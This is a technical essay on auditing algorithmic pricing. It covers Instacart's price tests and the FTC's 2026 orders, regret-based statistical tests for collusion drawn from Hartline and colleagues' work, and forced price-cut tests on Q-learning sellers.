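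The tests provide no evidence that prices varied with the traits in the survey. The researchers compared average prices between groups of shoppers, then used regression, which estimates the link between price and each trait while holding the others constant. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart made only small differences, none statistically significant. By a rough calculation, if basket totals at a store typically differed from their average by about 2.5%, comparing two equal groups drawn from 193 shoppers would usually detect an average difference of 1%. This is fairly good evidence against large price differences between, for example, men and women. The evidence is weaker for small groups, and for past use of Instacart, which the researchers recorded only in the Target tests. The tests can't show whether prices varied with things the researchers didn't ask about, such as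 the shopper's phone or browsing history.

Paired testing is a more direct way to study a trait. The auditor holds the store, item and time fixed and varies one attribute of the buyer. Investigators of housing discrimination, for instance, send two applicants with matching finances but different ethnic backgrounds to the same landlord. An online version could work like this:

1. Create two accounts with the same type of device, connection and purchase history.
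2. Choose one account at random and change a single attribute, such as the home postcode.
3. Request the same items from the same store at the same moment, and record both prices.
4. Repeat with many fresh pairs, including some in which the two accounts are identical.

The identical pairs measure how often prices differ for reasons unrelated to the attribute. If the seller shows a higher price to a random 10% of accounts, two identical accounts will see different prices 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so a single pair with different prices is weak evidence that the attribute matters. The auditor should also check which account is charged more. If the attribute has no effect, either account is equally likely to be charged more, and among 20 pairs whose prices differ, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. At that 18% rate, finding 20 such pairs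 would take about 111 pairs in all.

The Instacart test held the store, item and time fixed, but the volunteers differed in many ways, and regression can only partly correct for those differences. For example, price could be linked to income even if the software had no income data. Suppose a seller charges $5.50 in one district and $5.00 in another of equal size, and that 70% of shoppers in the more expensive district have high incomes, against 30% in the cheaper one. High-income shoppers then pay $5.35 on average and the others pay $5.15, even though the price depends only on the district.

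An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and miss that the software uses an attribute such as age. The software could charge older people more for coffee and less for tea, leaving the average price of a basket the same for everyone. A paired test can show that changing an attribute changes the price, but it may change other inputs too. A new postcode, for example, also changes the distance to a competing shop. To find out which inputs the software relied on, an inspector needs access to the model, and can then try feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs.

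### Why random and personal prices look alike

Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data, and that only 10 retail partners ran such tests. After publication, it said that the tests "are not dynamic pricing" and that prices never changed in real time (CBS, 2025). This does not address price differences between customers, which can exist even if each customer's price stays the same all week.

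The screenshots are consistent with random assignment. For instance, one shopper in the cheapest group saw the highest price for peanut butter and carrots, which would be odd if the software had simply estimated that this person wouldn't pay much. But software that estimates how much each person would pay for each product could produce the same pattern.

Randomly assigned prices can also look personalised. Experimenters often keep each customer in the same test group so that prices don't jump between visits, and a customer who always sees a higher price than a friend might reasonably suspect profiling. An auditor can also find apparent profiling by chance. If an auditor compares 20 items across five traits, about five of the 100 comparisons will pass the usual 5% significance test even if no trait matters. Conversely, personalised prices look random to an auditor who hasn't recorded the trait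 behind them. In a letter to the FTC, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said that consumers also struggle to tell a price based on supply and demand from one based on their personal data.

The seller's internal records could settle the matter.

| Record or check | Random experiment | Personalised price |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that assigns shoppers to prices | Uses a random number or a scrambled account number | Uses the shopper's data, or a score calculated from it |
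| Inputs to the price | Product, store and test group | Also purchase history, device or other personal data |
| Rerunning the software with one shopper's data changed | Same price | Price can change |
| Prices after the experiment | One price for everyone at the store | Different prices for different kinds of shopper |

An inspector would also need to know who was eligible for each test. A seller could use purchase histories to identify loyal customers, then randomise prices only among them, so no one else would risk seeing the higher price.

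The last row of the table matters because software can learn from price experiments how buyers respond, just as a Q-learning seller learns by trying random prices. If the seller stores the results with each shopper's history, it can later work out which kinds of people tolerate higher prices. So an experiment that assigns prices entirely at random can still supply the data for personalised pricing.

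Instacart's replies cannot replace these records. It told the researchers that retailers "set and control" their own prices, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it collected Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the findings appeared, Instacart ended retailers' price tests, which it described as random. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that retailers and food brands may still test promotions and discounts. This exception is significant because a personal discount changes what someone pays just as a personal price does. Instacart had already told the researchers that brands using its advertising product might draw on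 behavioural data to decide on discounts.

### The FTC's demand for internal records

On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. They must document their "inputs, tools and procedures", and the FTC is asking whether they charge people different prices for the same product because of personal data or loyalty programme membership. It is also asking whether ride-hailing and delivery companies use personal data, such as the offers a driver has accepted before, to set workers' pay.

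An earlier FTC inquiry shows why it matters which companies receive the agency's orders. In July 2024 the FTC sent orders to eight intermediaries, including the consultancy McKinsey and the pricing-software company Revionics. These firms could describe what their tools were able to do, but the users of those tools set the actual prices. The agency's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, closed that study, and the FTC now says it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from it, as Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*. Similarly, Groundwork Collaborative found that Instacart was able to use age, sex and household income in its experiments, but this is not evidence that it did.

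Several of the companies have denied personalising prices. In Durbin's *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use …* (2026), Delta says it has never used or tested fares that target individuals based on personal data, and does not plan to. JetBlue says all customers have access to the same fares. Instacart again says it does not use personal information to set prices and that retailers set the prices on its site. Delta's denial is compatible with its use of generative AI for some fares, since software can set a fare without knowing who will buy the ticket.

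The companies have 45 days from receiving their orders to respond, so the first answers are due around 12 December 2026. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to compel it. Lawsuits can also force disclosure, as they did with the rental-software company RealPage.

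How much the FTC learns will depend on the kind of record it gets. A written description of a company's procedures may be accurate but leave out a discount engine run by another department, or a test that ended last year. Logs of each price and the data the software used to set it would let the agency check the description. But the FTC says Congress has not given it the authority to ban personalised pricing outright. Its proposed policy would instead treat the practice as probably unlawful where shoppers reasonably expect everyone to be charged the same price and the seller does not clearly disclose that the price is personal, what it is based on and which types of data went into it.

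## Testing a seller's own pricing records

The price logs the FTC could demand would also let an auditor test for collusion. A pricing algorithm's log records what the seller charged and how much it sold, and from this an auditor can estimate whether other prices would have earned the seller more. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) turned this idea into a statistical test, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extended the test to sellers that never try some prices.

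The auditor does not need access to the code. The records also come from the live market, which matters because a seller could design software that behaves well only during an official test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

### Two measures of regret

A seller's regret is the extra profit per round that it could have earned by pricing differently, if its rivals' prices and the market had stayed as they were. A round is one pricing decision. If each unit costs *c*, and the seller would have sold xₜ(p) units at price *p* in round *t*, its profit at that price is

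uₜ(p) = (p − c) × xₜ(p)

Best-in-hindsight regret compares the prices the seller charged, pₜ, with the best single price over all *T* rounds:

best-in-hindsight regret = max over p of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, compares them with the best replacement rule, σ, which gives one substitute for each price the seller used:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

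A replacement rule might change every price of 10 to 8 and leave every price of 6 alone. It can't treat two rounds with the same price differently, so the auditor doesn't blame the seller for failing to foresee what happened in a particular round.

Suppose each unit costs 4. In ten rounds the seller charges 10, and demand at prices of 10, 8 and 6 would be 2, 4 and 5 units. In another ten rounds it charges 6, and demand at the same three prices would be 0, 2 and 8 units.

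| | Profit at 10 | Profit at 8 | Profit at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each round in which it charged 10 | **12** | 16 | 10 |
| Each round in which it charged 6 | 0 | 8 | **16** |
| All twenty rounds at one price | 120 | 240 | 260 |

The seller earns 10 × 12 + 10 × 16 = 280. The best fixed price, 6, would have earned 260, so best-in-hindsight regret is (260 − 280) ÷ 20 = −1 per round, and the seller passes a test based on that measure. But charging 8 whenever it charged 10 would have earned the seller 10 × 16 + 10 × 16 = 320. Calibrated regret is therefore (320 − 280) ÷ 20 = 2 per round, a seventh of the seller's average profit, and the seller fails unless the auditor tolerates regret that high.

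The two measures disagree because the seller evidently knew something about demand. It charged less in the rounds when a low price worked best, and it gained enough from this to hide its overpricing in the other ten rounds from the best-in-hindsight measure. Calibrated regret is never lower than best-in-hindsight regret, because the replacement rules it considers include replacing every price with the same one.

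### Why low regret counts as competition

Hartline and colleagues start from the principle that a seller isn't colluding if its prices are close to a best response to its market, including its rivals' current prices. A colluding seller keeps its prices above the best response.

When both sellers in the standard test market charge the monopoly price, each has a calibrated regret of 0.074 per period, which is the profit it gives up by not cutting its price. Retaliation might make the cut unprofitable in the long run, but the calculation leaves retaliation out because fear of it sustains tacit collusion. If both sellers charge 1.77, close to what Q-learning sellers typically reach, each has a regret of about 0.030, or 9% of its profit, and if both charge the competitive price, regret is zero.

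Some known algorithms guarantee a seller low regret in the long run, whatever its rivals do. This makes low regret a workable legal duty, because no seller would breach it through someone else's conduct. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which prices can vary together but no seller that knows its own price could expect to gain by charging a different one.

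The test has to allow for rivals' prices moving together, because sellers often respond to the same news. For instance, hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week and can raise their weekday prices without colluding.

Best-in-hindsight regret would be a poor substitute for calibrated regret. In an example from Hartline and colleagues (2024), one seller can recognise buyers who place a low value on both products. It offers those buyers a price of 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it does have calibrated regret, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

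Hartline and colleagues (2025) show that the weaker test can fail even if nobody has private information. Many learning algorithms favour whichever price would have earned the most so far. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller can steer a rival that uses such an algorithm into charging more than the equilibrium price for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, yet each seller's best-in-hindsight regret approaches zero.

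Failing the stronger test doesn't prove collusion, because a seller with bad software can fail it too. Hartline and colleagues accept this, but argue that good algorithms are readily available and that a profit-seeking seller has no sensible reason to use one that doesn't optimise. This argument is fair to a large online retailer but harsh on a small shop that sets prices by adding 10% to its costs. A seller can also fail by charging too little, perhaps to attract its first customers. The auditor should therefore check whether the replacement prices that would have raised profit are lower or higher than those the seller charged.

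### Estimating sales at other prices

The worked example assumed that the auditor knew how much the seller would have sold at 8, a price it never charged. Real records don't contain this, but the auditor can estimate it if the seller sometimes experiments with its prices.

For each round, the auditor needs the probability the software assigned to each price, the price it drew and the quantity sold. The auditor estimates demand at the price charged by dividing the quantity sold by the probability of choosing that price, and sets the estimate for every other price in that round to zero.

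Suppose in the rounds when the seller usually charged 10, its software had a 10% chance of choosing 8 instead. Whenever it chose 8, it sold 4 units, so the auditor records 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40. In the other 90% of rounds, the auditor records zero for the price of 8. The average is 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is the true demand at that price. The estimate for any single round is badly wrong, but the errors tend to cancel over many rounds.

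The auditor then calculates regret as follows:

1. For each pair of prices, estimate how much more the seller would have earned by charging the second whenever it charged the first.
2. For each price the seller used, take the largest such gain, or zero if no replacement would have helped, and add up the results.
3. Repeat this for every unit cost the seller might plausibly have, and keep the lowest total.
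4. Add a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the result is at most 2*r*, where *r* is the target level of regret.

The error margin puts the burden of proof on the seller, since one that provides too little data fails even if it prices competitively.

Hartline and colleagues prove that the test is reliable after this many rounds:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄ ÷ r)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here *k* is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them, and π is the lowest probability the software gives any price. Demand in each round lies between 0 and 1, as when a single visitor either buys or doesn't. With at least *T* rounds, a seller whose true regret is at most *r* passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a seller whose regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost fails with probability at least 1 − α. A seller between those levels may pass or fail.

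The test needs a very large number of rounds. If a seller has three possible prices, the highest of which is 1, and its software chooses each at least 1% of the time, testing for a target regret of 0.05 with 95% reliability takes about 430 million rounds. A website that set a separate price for each of 5 million daily visits would reach that total in three months, but a seller that set one price an hour would need 49,000 years. In the standard test market, with 15 possible prices and the same 1% minimum, catching sellers whose regret is 0.03 would take about 720 billion rounds.

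A sharper proof alone wouldn't remove the need for so much data, because the test's error margin shrinks no faster than the formula implies. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need a quarter as many rounds to pass. Hartline and colleagues (2025) say the method suits online markets with frequent transactions, and leave finding a version that needs less data as an open problem.

A seller whose software doesn't experiment enough can add random prices. To give each of *k* prices a probability of at least π, it picks a price at random in a fraction *k*π of rounds and uses its usual algorithm in the rest. If the highest price is 1, this adds at most *k*π to its regret per round. The seller with three prices would randomise 3% of the time, losing at most 0.03 per round. Randomising less would reduce this loss, but halving π would nearly quadruple the number of rounds it needs.

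### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 test requires the software to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. A seller may have ordinary reasons to exclude some prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 version allows this, but for the excluded prices the auditor assumes the demand that would make the seller's regret highest while still being consistent with the records.

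Buyers don't normally buy more when the price rises, so sales at an untried price can't exceed sales at the nearest lower price the seller tried. The auditor assumes the two are equal, or that everyone would have bought if the seller tried no lower price. Hartline and colleagues call the regret calculated this way pessimistic regret.

For a seller that charges 2.99 and never 3.00, this assumption does little harm, since it adds at most one cent per unit to the apparent gain from charging 3.00. Larger gaps between the prices tried can cause more serious errors. In the worked example, 6 was the best price in ten of the rounds. If the software tried no other price in those rounds, the auditor would assume that the seller could have sold the same 8 units at 10, for a profit of 48 per round instead of 16. The best price would then look like a costly mistake. The seller still has to try higher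 prices occasionally to show that it would have lost customers by charging them.

Some competitive sellers will fail the test as a result, and Hartline and colleagues prove that no test can avoid this entirely. Two markets can produce identical records if they differ only in demand at a price the seller never tried. Hartline and colleagues' test is at least as lenient as any other that reliably fails sellers with persistent regret.

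Sellers may also be unable or unwilling to hand over the probabilities behind their prices. If an algorithm changes its behaviour slowly, the auditor can estimate these probabilities from how often the algorithm charged each price over a period. But no test can yet confirm from the records that the algorithm changed slowly.

### How an inflated cost can hide high prices

An auditor seldom knows a seller's exact costs, and a high price looks reasonable if costs are high. The test resolves this uncertainty in the seller's favor by using the cost within an allowed range that makes the seller's regret lowest.

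In the worked example, charging 10 was the best choice in the first ten rounds only if the unit cost was at least 6, and charging 6 was the best choice in the other rounds only if it was at most 5.33. No single cost justifies both prices, but calibrated regret falls from 2 at a cost of 4 to 0.67 at a cost of 5.33. An auditor who tolerates a regret of 1 would therefore fail the seller if the cost is known to be 4, but pass it if costs of up to 5.33 are allowed.

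A steady price is easier to justify because there is only one price to explain. In the standard market, where each unit costs 1, a seller that charges 1.77 against a rival charging the same would have no regret if its cost were 1.34. To catch this seller, the auditor has to rule out costs a third higher than the true one.

Hartline and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a simulation. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used a simple form of Q-learning that keeps no record of past prices. After a million rounds they had usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the most profitable equilibrium was 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor thought its cost could be 0.3. These comparisons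 leave out the error margin. The sellers experimented so little that including it would have made every seller fail, even after a million rounds.

The software in the simulation had the correct cost from the start, but real sellers could give their software an inflated cost or ignore information that would have led them to charge less. Hartline and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the test can't detect sellers that consistently act as if their costs were higher than they are, and compare this to the difficulty courts have in determining what human managers were thinking.

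The remedy is to investigate costs separately. American antitrust law treats some conduct, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without examining its effects, and judges other conduct by its purpose, effects and context under a "rule of reason". Hartline and colleagues see a duty to pass the audit as a per se rule, and would use the rule of reason to decide which costs are credible. Outside suppliers of pricing software could also be required to log the costs their clients enter.

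### A good record from a bad algorithm

Suppose a seller's software flips a coin on its first day. If the coin lands heads, the software permanently runs a collusive algorithm, and if it lands tails, a competitive one. After tails, the seller's records show low regret and the seller passes the test. Hartline and colleagues say the seller should pass even if the auditor knows about the coin, because their test is based on what the seller actually did.

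They also prove that records alone aren't enough to judge the algorithm itself, because the records show only what happened after one result of the coin flip. The same problem can arise in commercial software without a coin flip, since chance events early in learning can lead the same algorithm to different strategies, and a policy that prices competitively against one rival may collude with another.

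A pass applies only to the period that the records cover, so a regulator would have to repeat the test. An inspector with access to the software could also calculate a rival's exact best response to a pricing policy that is held fixed.

### High prices without threats

Low regret on one side of a market doesn't guarantee competitive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers who have no costs and offer identical products. In each round, a buyer who will pay up to 1 buys from the cheaper seller. Competition should drive the price close to zero.

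One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm whose best-in-hindsight regret approaches zero. The other, the optimiser, draws its price from the same probability distribution in every round. It never reacts to the learner, so it can't threaten to punish a price cut.

Suppose the optimiser picks a price at random between 0 and 1. If the learner charges *p*, it makes the sale whenever the optimiser's price is higher, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. Its average earnings, *p*(1 − *p*), are highest at a price of 0.5, so it settles there and earns 0.25 per round. The optimiser sells in the half of rounds when its price is below 0.5, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 per round. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price, and both sellers benefit.

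The optimiser can do better still. If prices can take any value, the probability of charging more than *p* under its best distribution is 0.37 ÷ *p*, for prices from 0.37 to just under 1. Every price in that range then earns the learner 0.37. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes the highest price slightly more profitable, so the learner settles just below 1 and sells only when the optimiser draws its top price. Each seller earns about 0.37, or 1/e, and buyers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same figures numerically for markets with a limited set of prices.

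Neither seller has a reason to switch to another algorithm. The learner is making the best response to a fixed distribution. If it also keeps its calibrated regret low, no other algorithm would earn the optimiser noticeably more in the long run. This challenges Calvano and colleagues' view that prices stay high only because of a reward-punishment scheme or because someone has failed to optimise.

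The effect is probably weaker in most real markets, because buyers in this model can buy only from the two sellers and will pay any price up to 1. The proof that covers every algorithm of the learner's type also guarantees the optimiser only about 1% of monopoly revenue, far less than it earns in these examples.

The standard market, where products differ and buyers can leave, is a milder case. The slow seller that charged 1.64 against fast software would do just as well against a low-regret learner, which would settle on the same responding price, 1.545. Both prices are well below the monopoly price.

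In the first market, the learner would pass the audit if its calibrated regret were low. The optimiser would fail badly, since the learner nearly always charges just under 1. The optimiser would apparently have earned almost 1 instead of 0.37 by slightly undercutting that price in every round. Hartline and colleagues (2025) make this point in reply to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, and add that the two sellers can't both have low calibrated regret while prices stay above the competitive level. An auditor therefore has to test every seller in the market, because one seller passing doesn't show that prices are competitive.

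Testing every seller separately may still miss collusion. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that bidders in auctions can coordinate profitably while each bidder's own record looks competitive, and that under some conditions a regret audit would also miss the coordination.

It is less clear that a seller like the optimiser should fail. It couldn't have earned almost 1 per round, because the learner would have lowered its own price in response to constant undercutting. The slow seller in the standard market is in the same position. If its rival's price had stayed at 1.545, it would have earned 0.254 by charging about 1.50, compared with the 0.237 it earned at 1.64. The audit counts the difference as regret, although a lasting cut would have led the rival to charge less and left the slow seller worse off. The fast rival, whose reactions make price cuts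 unattractive, has no regret and passes.

In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) calls a seller that commits to high prices non-competitive, but leaves open whether it is colluding. He notes that the records don't show whether a seller is committing to high prices or simply charging too much out of ignorance. Regulators face a similar difficulty. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the economist Mallesh Pai says that without some notion of a threat or an agreement, they will find it very hard to object to prices that "feel wrong".

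A regulator could avoid this difficulty by requiring sellers to keep their regret low, so that it wouldn't have to prove collusion. The requirement would cover even sellers that hadn't threatened anyone or agreed to anything, which goes well beyond current American law.

### Building low regret into the software

Chassang and Ortner (2023), in *Regulating Collusion*, propose controlling regret while the software is running. As Hartline and colleagues (2025) describe the proposal, each seller would attach a monitoring program, or "pricing wrapper", to its pricing algorithm. The wrapper would ensure that the two together satisfied a no-regret condition.

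| | Audit of records | Pricing wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After the seller has set its prices | While the seller is setting prices |
| What the seller must do | Keep detailed records and experiment enough | Run the wrapper with its own algorithm |
| What the regulator checks | Estimated regret over a past period | That the wrapper is in place and works |
| What it establishes | That one record is consistent with competition | That the combined software will keep regret low |

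A wrapper could prevent harm that an audit would only find later. It would also reduce the coin-flip problem, because the guarantee would cover whichever algorithm the seller ran. But the regulator would have to make sure sellers didn't disable it or feed it false costs. If the wrapper controlled only best-in-hindsight regret, a seller could still steer a rival into high prices, as in the 2025 example.

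The proposal grew out of a test that Chassang and three colleagues developed for procurement auctions. In that test, the analyst uses every firm's bids and the known rules of the auction to work out what a different bid would have won. The test also allows costs to change between auctions, whereas Hartline and colleagues assume that a seller's cost stays fixed. That assumption is a weakness for products such as petrol, whose wholesale price moves daily, because a seller that rightly raised its price when its costs went up could appear to have regret.

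Some recent laws and bills instead restrict pricing algorithms or the information that passes between them. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) argues that a ban on all implicit exchange of information is incompatible with good learning. The seller in the worked example earned 20 more than the best fixed price would have, because its prices reflected useful information about the market. The paper proves that in some games, learners with low calibrated regret necessarily gain in this way, even if they observe only their own payoffs.

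In a simplified version of the proof, a learner has three actions. One pays ½ per round in the first half of the game and −1 in the second, another pays −1 and then 1, and the third always pays 0. No fixed action earns more than zero in total. But a learner that avoids calibrated regret has to use the first action early on and then mostly switch to the second. This earns it at least ¼ per round on average and makes its own history of actions valuable information.

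The proof relies on games built to produce this effect, so it is a better argument against a blanket ban than against narrower rules. Hartline and colleagues themselves support closer scrutiny of shared software suppliers and of systems that pool rivals' sensitive data. They also suggest legal safe harbours for algorithms that pass a statistical test on their records. Few sellers outside the busiest online markets would have enough data to qualify under the current test.

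## Forcing price cuts on Q-learning sellers

A seller's records show only how its rivals reacted to prices it charged. An auditor who can run the software can also test other prices by forcing a price cut on one seller and recording how the other responds. Calvano and colleagues used this forced-deviation test in their 2020 experiment to find out why their sellers kept prices high. The sellers might have overlooked a chance to earn more, or they might have learned that a price cut would bring retaliation. Calvano and colleagues count only the second as collusion.

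### The original test

Calvano and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning sellers until their policies stopped changing, then froze the policies. They tested each pair as follows:

1. Let both sellers charge the prices they have settled on.
2. For one period, make one seller charge whatever would earn it the most in that period if its rival's price stayed the same.
3. Let that seller follow its own frozen policy again.
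4. Record both prices as they settle, and compare the seller's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

Among pairs that settled on a single shared price, the most common price was 1.78. The most profitable cut from there is to 1.62, which raises the seller's profit from 0.322 to 0.354 for one period. In the next period, the rival drops to about 1.54 on average, and the seller charges slightly more. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.252, so the seller loses 0.067 in that period after discounting, more than twice what it gained from the cut.

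After a forced price cut, prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it typically reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4%.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts and then to forgive them. They had other reasons for this reading. When a seller made only a small cut, both sellers went lower still in the next period, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. Sellers also competed much harder when punishment couldn't work. With a discount factor of 0.35, which gave little weight to later losses, their collusion index by profit fell to 0.16, close to the 0.12 that rounding up to the next available price can produce. Sellers with no memory of past prices scored only slightly above that level.

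Ordinary competition could explain the rival's first reaction, since 1.54 is also about the most profitable price against a seller that stays at 1.62. It could also explain the further drop after a small cut, because the most profitable price against 1.74 is about 1.59. But it doesn't explain the return to 1.78, because sellers that maximized only current profit would keep cutting until they reached the competitive price.

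### Genuine and spurious collusion

In a 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues use the term "spurious collusion" for high prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design or can't be an equilibrium. They contrast it with genuine collusion, in which the algorithms have learned collusive strategies.

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that the way a seller experiments can determine which of the two occurs. Their own sellers experimented at random, but a seller can also experiment mechanically. If every entry in its table starts far too high, any price it tries earns less than its entry indicated. The entry then falls, and the seller moves on to a price it hasn't tried yet. In the 2020 experiment, sellers that started this way and never chose at random reached almost the monopoly price.

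Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that the 2023 paper classifies such prices as spurious and those learned through random experimentation as genuine. It bases the second classification on how the sellers reacted to forced price cuts and on the finding that prices depended on how much the sellers valued future profit. Much of the evidence for genuine collusion therefore comes from forcing price cuts.

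### Price rises set off the same price war

Writing for competition authorities in 2020, Calvano and colleagues described price wars that start whenever a firm tries to cheat. In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that price rises also set off aggressive price wars.

Punishing a price increase is strange behaviour for a cartel. If one seller raises its price from 1.78 to 1.93 while the other stays put, the other's profit rises from 0.322 to 0.399. The seller that raised its price sees its profit fall to 0.257, which is already a deterrent. Epivent and Lambin also found that sellers can settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalise moves away from them, though human colluders would have no reason to defend such prices.

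Epivent and Lambin accept that this behaviour is consistent with equilibrium. A seller that starts a price war after any unexpected price, even a higher one, still makes price cuts unprofitable. But their finding makes it hard to describe the price war as a response to cheating. In separate theoretical work, Lambin goes further and argues that prices rise because the sellers learn simultaneously, and that the apparent punishments are spurious.

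### The same pattern without an equilibrium

A second objection is that the pattern can appear even when one seller is passing up an easy profit. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, show this in a version of the market with only two prices, the monopoly price of 1.925 and the competitive price of 1.473. Each policy then covers four situations, and there are only 256 possible pairs of policies, whereas with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits.

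In one example, both sellers charge the low price only if seller 1 undercut seller 2 in the previous period. Both start at the high price, and the auditor forces seller 1 to cut its price.

| Period | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Seller 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | High | High | 0.3375 |
| Forced cut | Low | High | 0.3679 |
| Next period | Low | Low | 0.2229 |
| Period after that | High | High | 0.3375 |

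When seller 1 cuts its price, seller 2 responds, prices recover, and seller 1 loses overall if its discount factor is above about 0.27. But seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 undercuts it, so seller 2 could keep charging the low price and earn 0.3679 a period instead of 0.3375. These policies therefore aren't an equilibrium.

Forcing a cut on seller 2 would have exposed the problem in this example. But with 15 prices, a seller can depart from its policy in far more ways, including cuts that last many periods. Den Boer and colleagues therefore also call for tests of permanent price rises and cuts.

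In 1,000 simulations of Q-learning in the two-price market, both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, but only about 43% of the simulations ended in an equilibrium with policies that punish price cuts. Much of the high pricing therefore occurred without such an equilibrium. These proportions may differ in a market with more prices, where sellers can learn more varied responses.

They also complained that Calvano and colleagues mostly reported averages. An average drop and recovery could hide many runs in which the rival did something else. They asked for a precise definition of punishment and a count of the runs that met it.

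### Repeating the test on 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso largely settled the question about averages in 2026. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the standard test market, froze their policies, and analysed every pair separately. After a forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both prices returned to their earlier level or repeating cycle, taking just under five periods on average.

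The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%. On average, the seller gained 0.035 in the period of the cut and lost a discounted 0.208 in later periods. In the other 78 pairs, the rival still responded, but too mildly to cancel the gain.

They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price to about 1.51 on average before prices recovered. This confirms Epivent and Lambin's finding on a large set of sellers for which the original test also works.

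### Random policies also return to their old prices

Frozen policies may be enough to explain why prices recover after a cut, even though the recovery resembles forgiveness. Each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. If all situations lead to the same resting point, as they did in most of the trained pairs, prices will return there after any disturbance.

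Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random values and ran the same test on them to see how much of the recovery came from training.

| After a forced cut | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Prices return exactly to where they were | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average time to return | 5.1 periods | 14.1 periods |
| Returns that end with a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

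Training clearly made the return faster and more reliable. But a return by itself is weak evidence that a seller has learned to forgive, because random policies also return 70% of the time. High prices are also weak evidence of learning, because 13 of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. This comparison concerns only the return and doesn't explain why the trained sellers made price cuts unprofitable.

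### Sellers that face a real punisher

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a rule that charges a high price until the other seller undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. They started each of the 2,048 trained sellers against this rule with both prices high. Within four periods, 77% had undercut it, and none of those went back to cooperating. Sellers that had learned that price cuts bring retaliation might be expected to avoid provoking a rival that retaliates.

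I think this test is less damaging than it sounds, because the frozen sellers had learned with a different partner and couldn't adapt to the new one. A seller might be able to deter its old partner from undercutting and still respond badly to a new one. The result does show that most of them hadn't learned a general rule against undercutting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that a table with one period of memory can hold a proper punishment strategy by writing two such strategies by hand in tables of the same size. One charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was too low, and returns to the high price when the rival does. The other punishes forever, because it charges the competitive price again whenever that was its own last price. Against a scripted rival that cut its price for five periods, the first punished for exactly five periods and the second never stopped.

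The learned tables were irregular almost everywhere, unlike the hand-written ones, which had clear bands of high and low prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared each seller's responses to different rival prices with those that would have maximised its profit for one period. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise and fall together, averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84.

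### Finding the most profitable response

In the forced-deviation test, the seller cuts its price once and then returns to its learned policy. A seller could instead keep cutting, wait for its rival to recover before cutting again, or follow some more complicated plan. If the rival's policy is frozen, an auditor can calculate the best possible plan exactly.

Call the current situation *s*, meaning the pair of prices from the last period. The rival's policy gives its next price, *r*(*s*). The seller's own choice, *p*, then determines both its profit and the next situation, which is the pair (*p*, *r*(*s*)). The value of a situation, *V*, is the most the seller can earn from there on:

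V(*s*) = max over *p* of [π(*p*, *r*(*s*)) + δ × V(*p*, *r*(*s*))]

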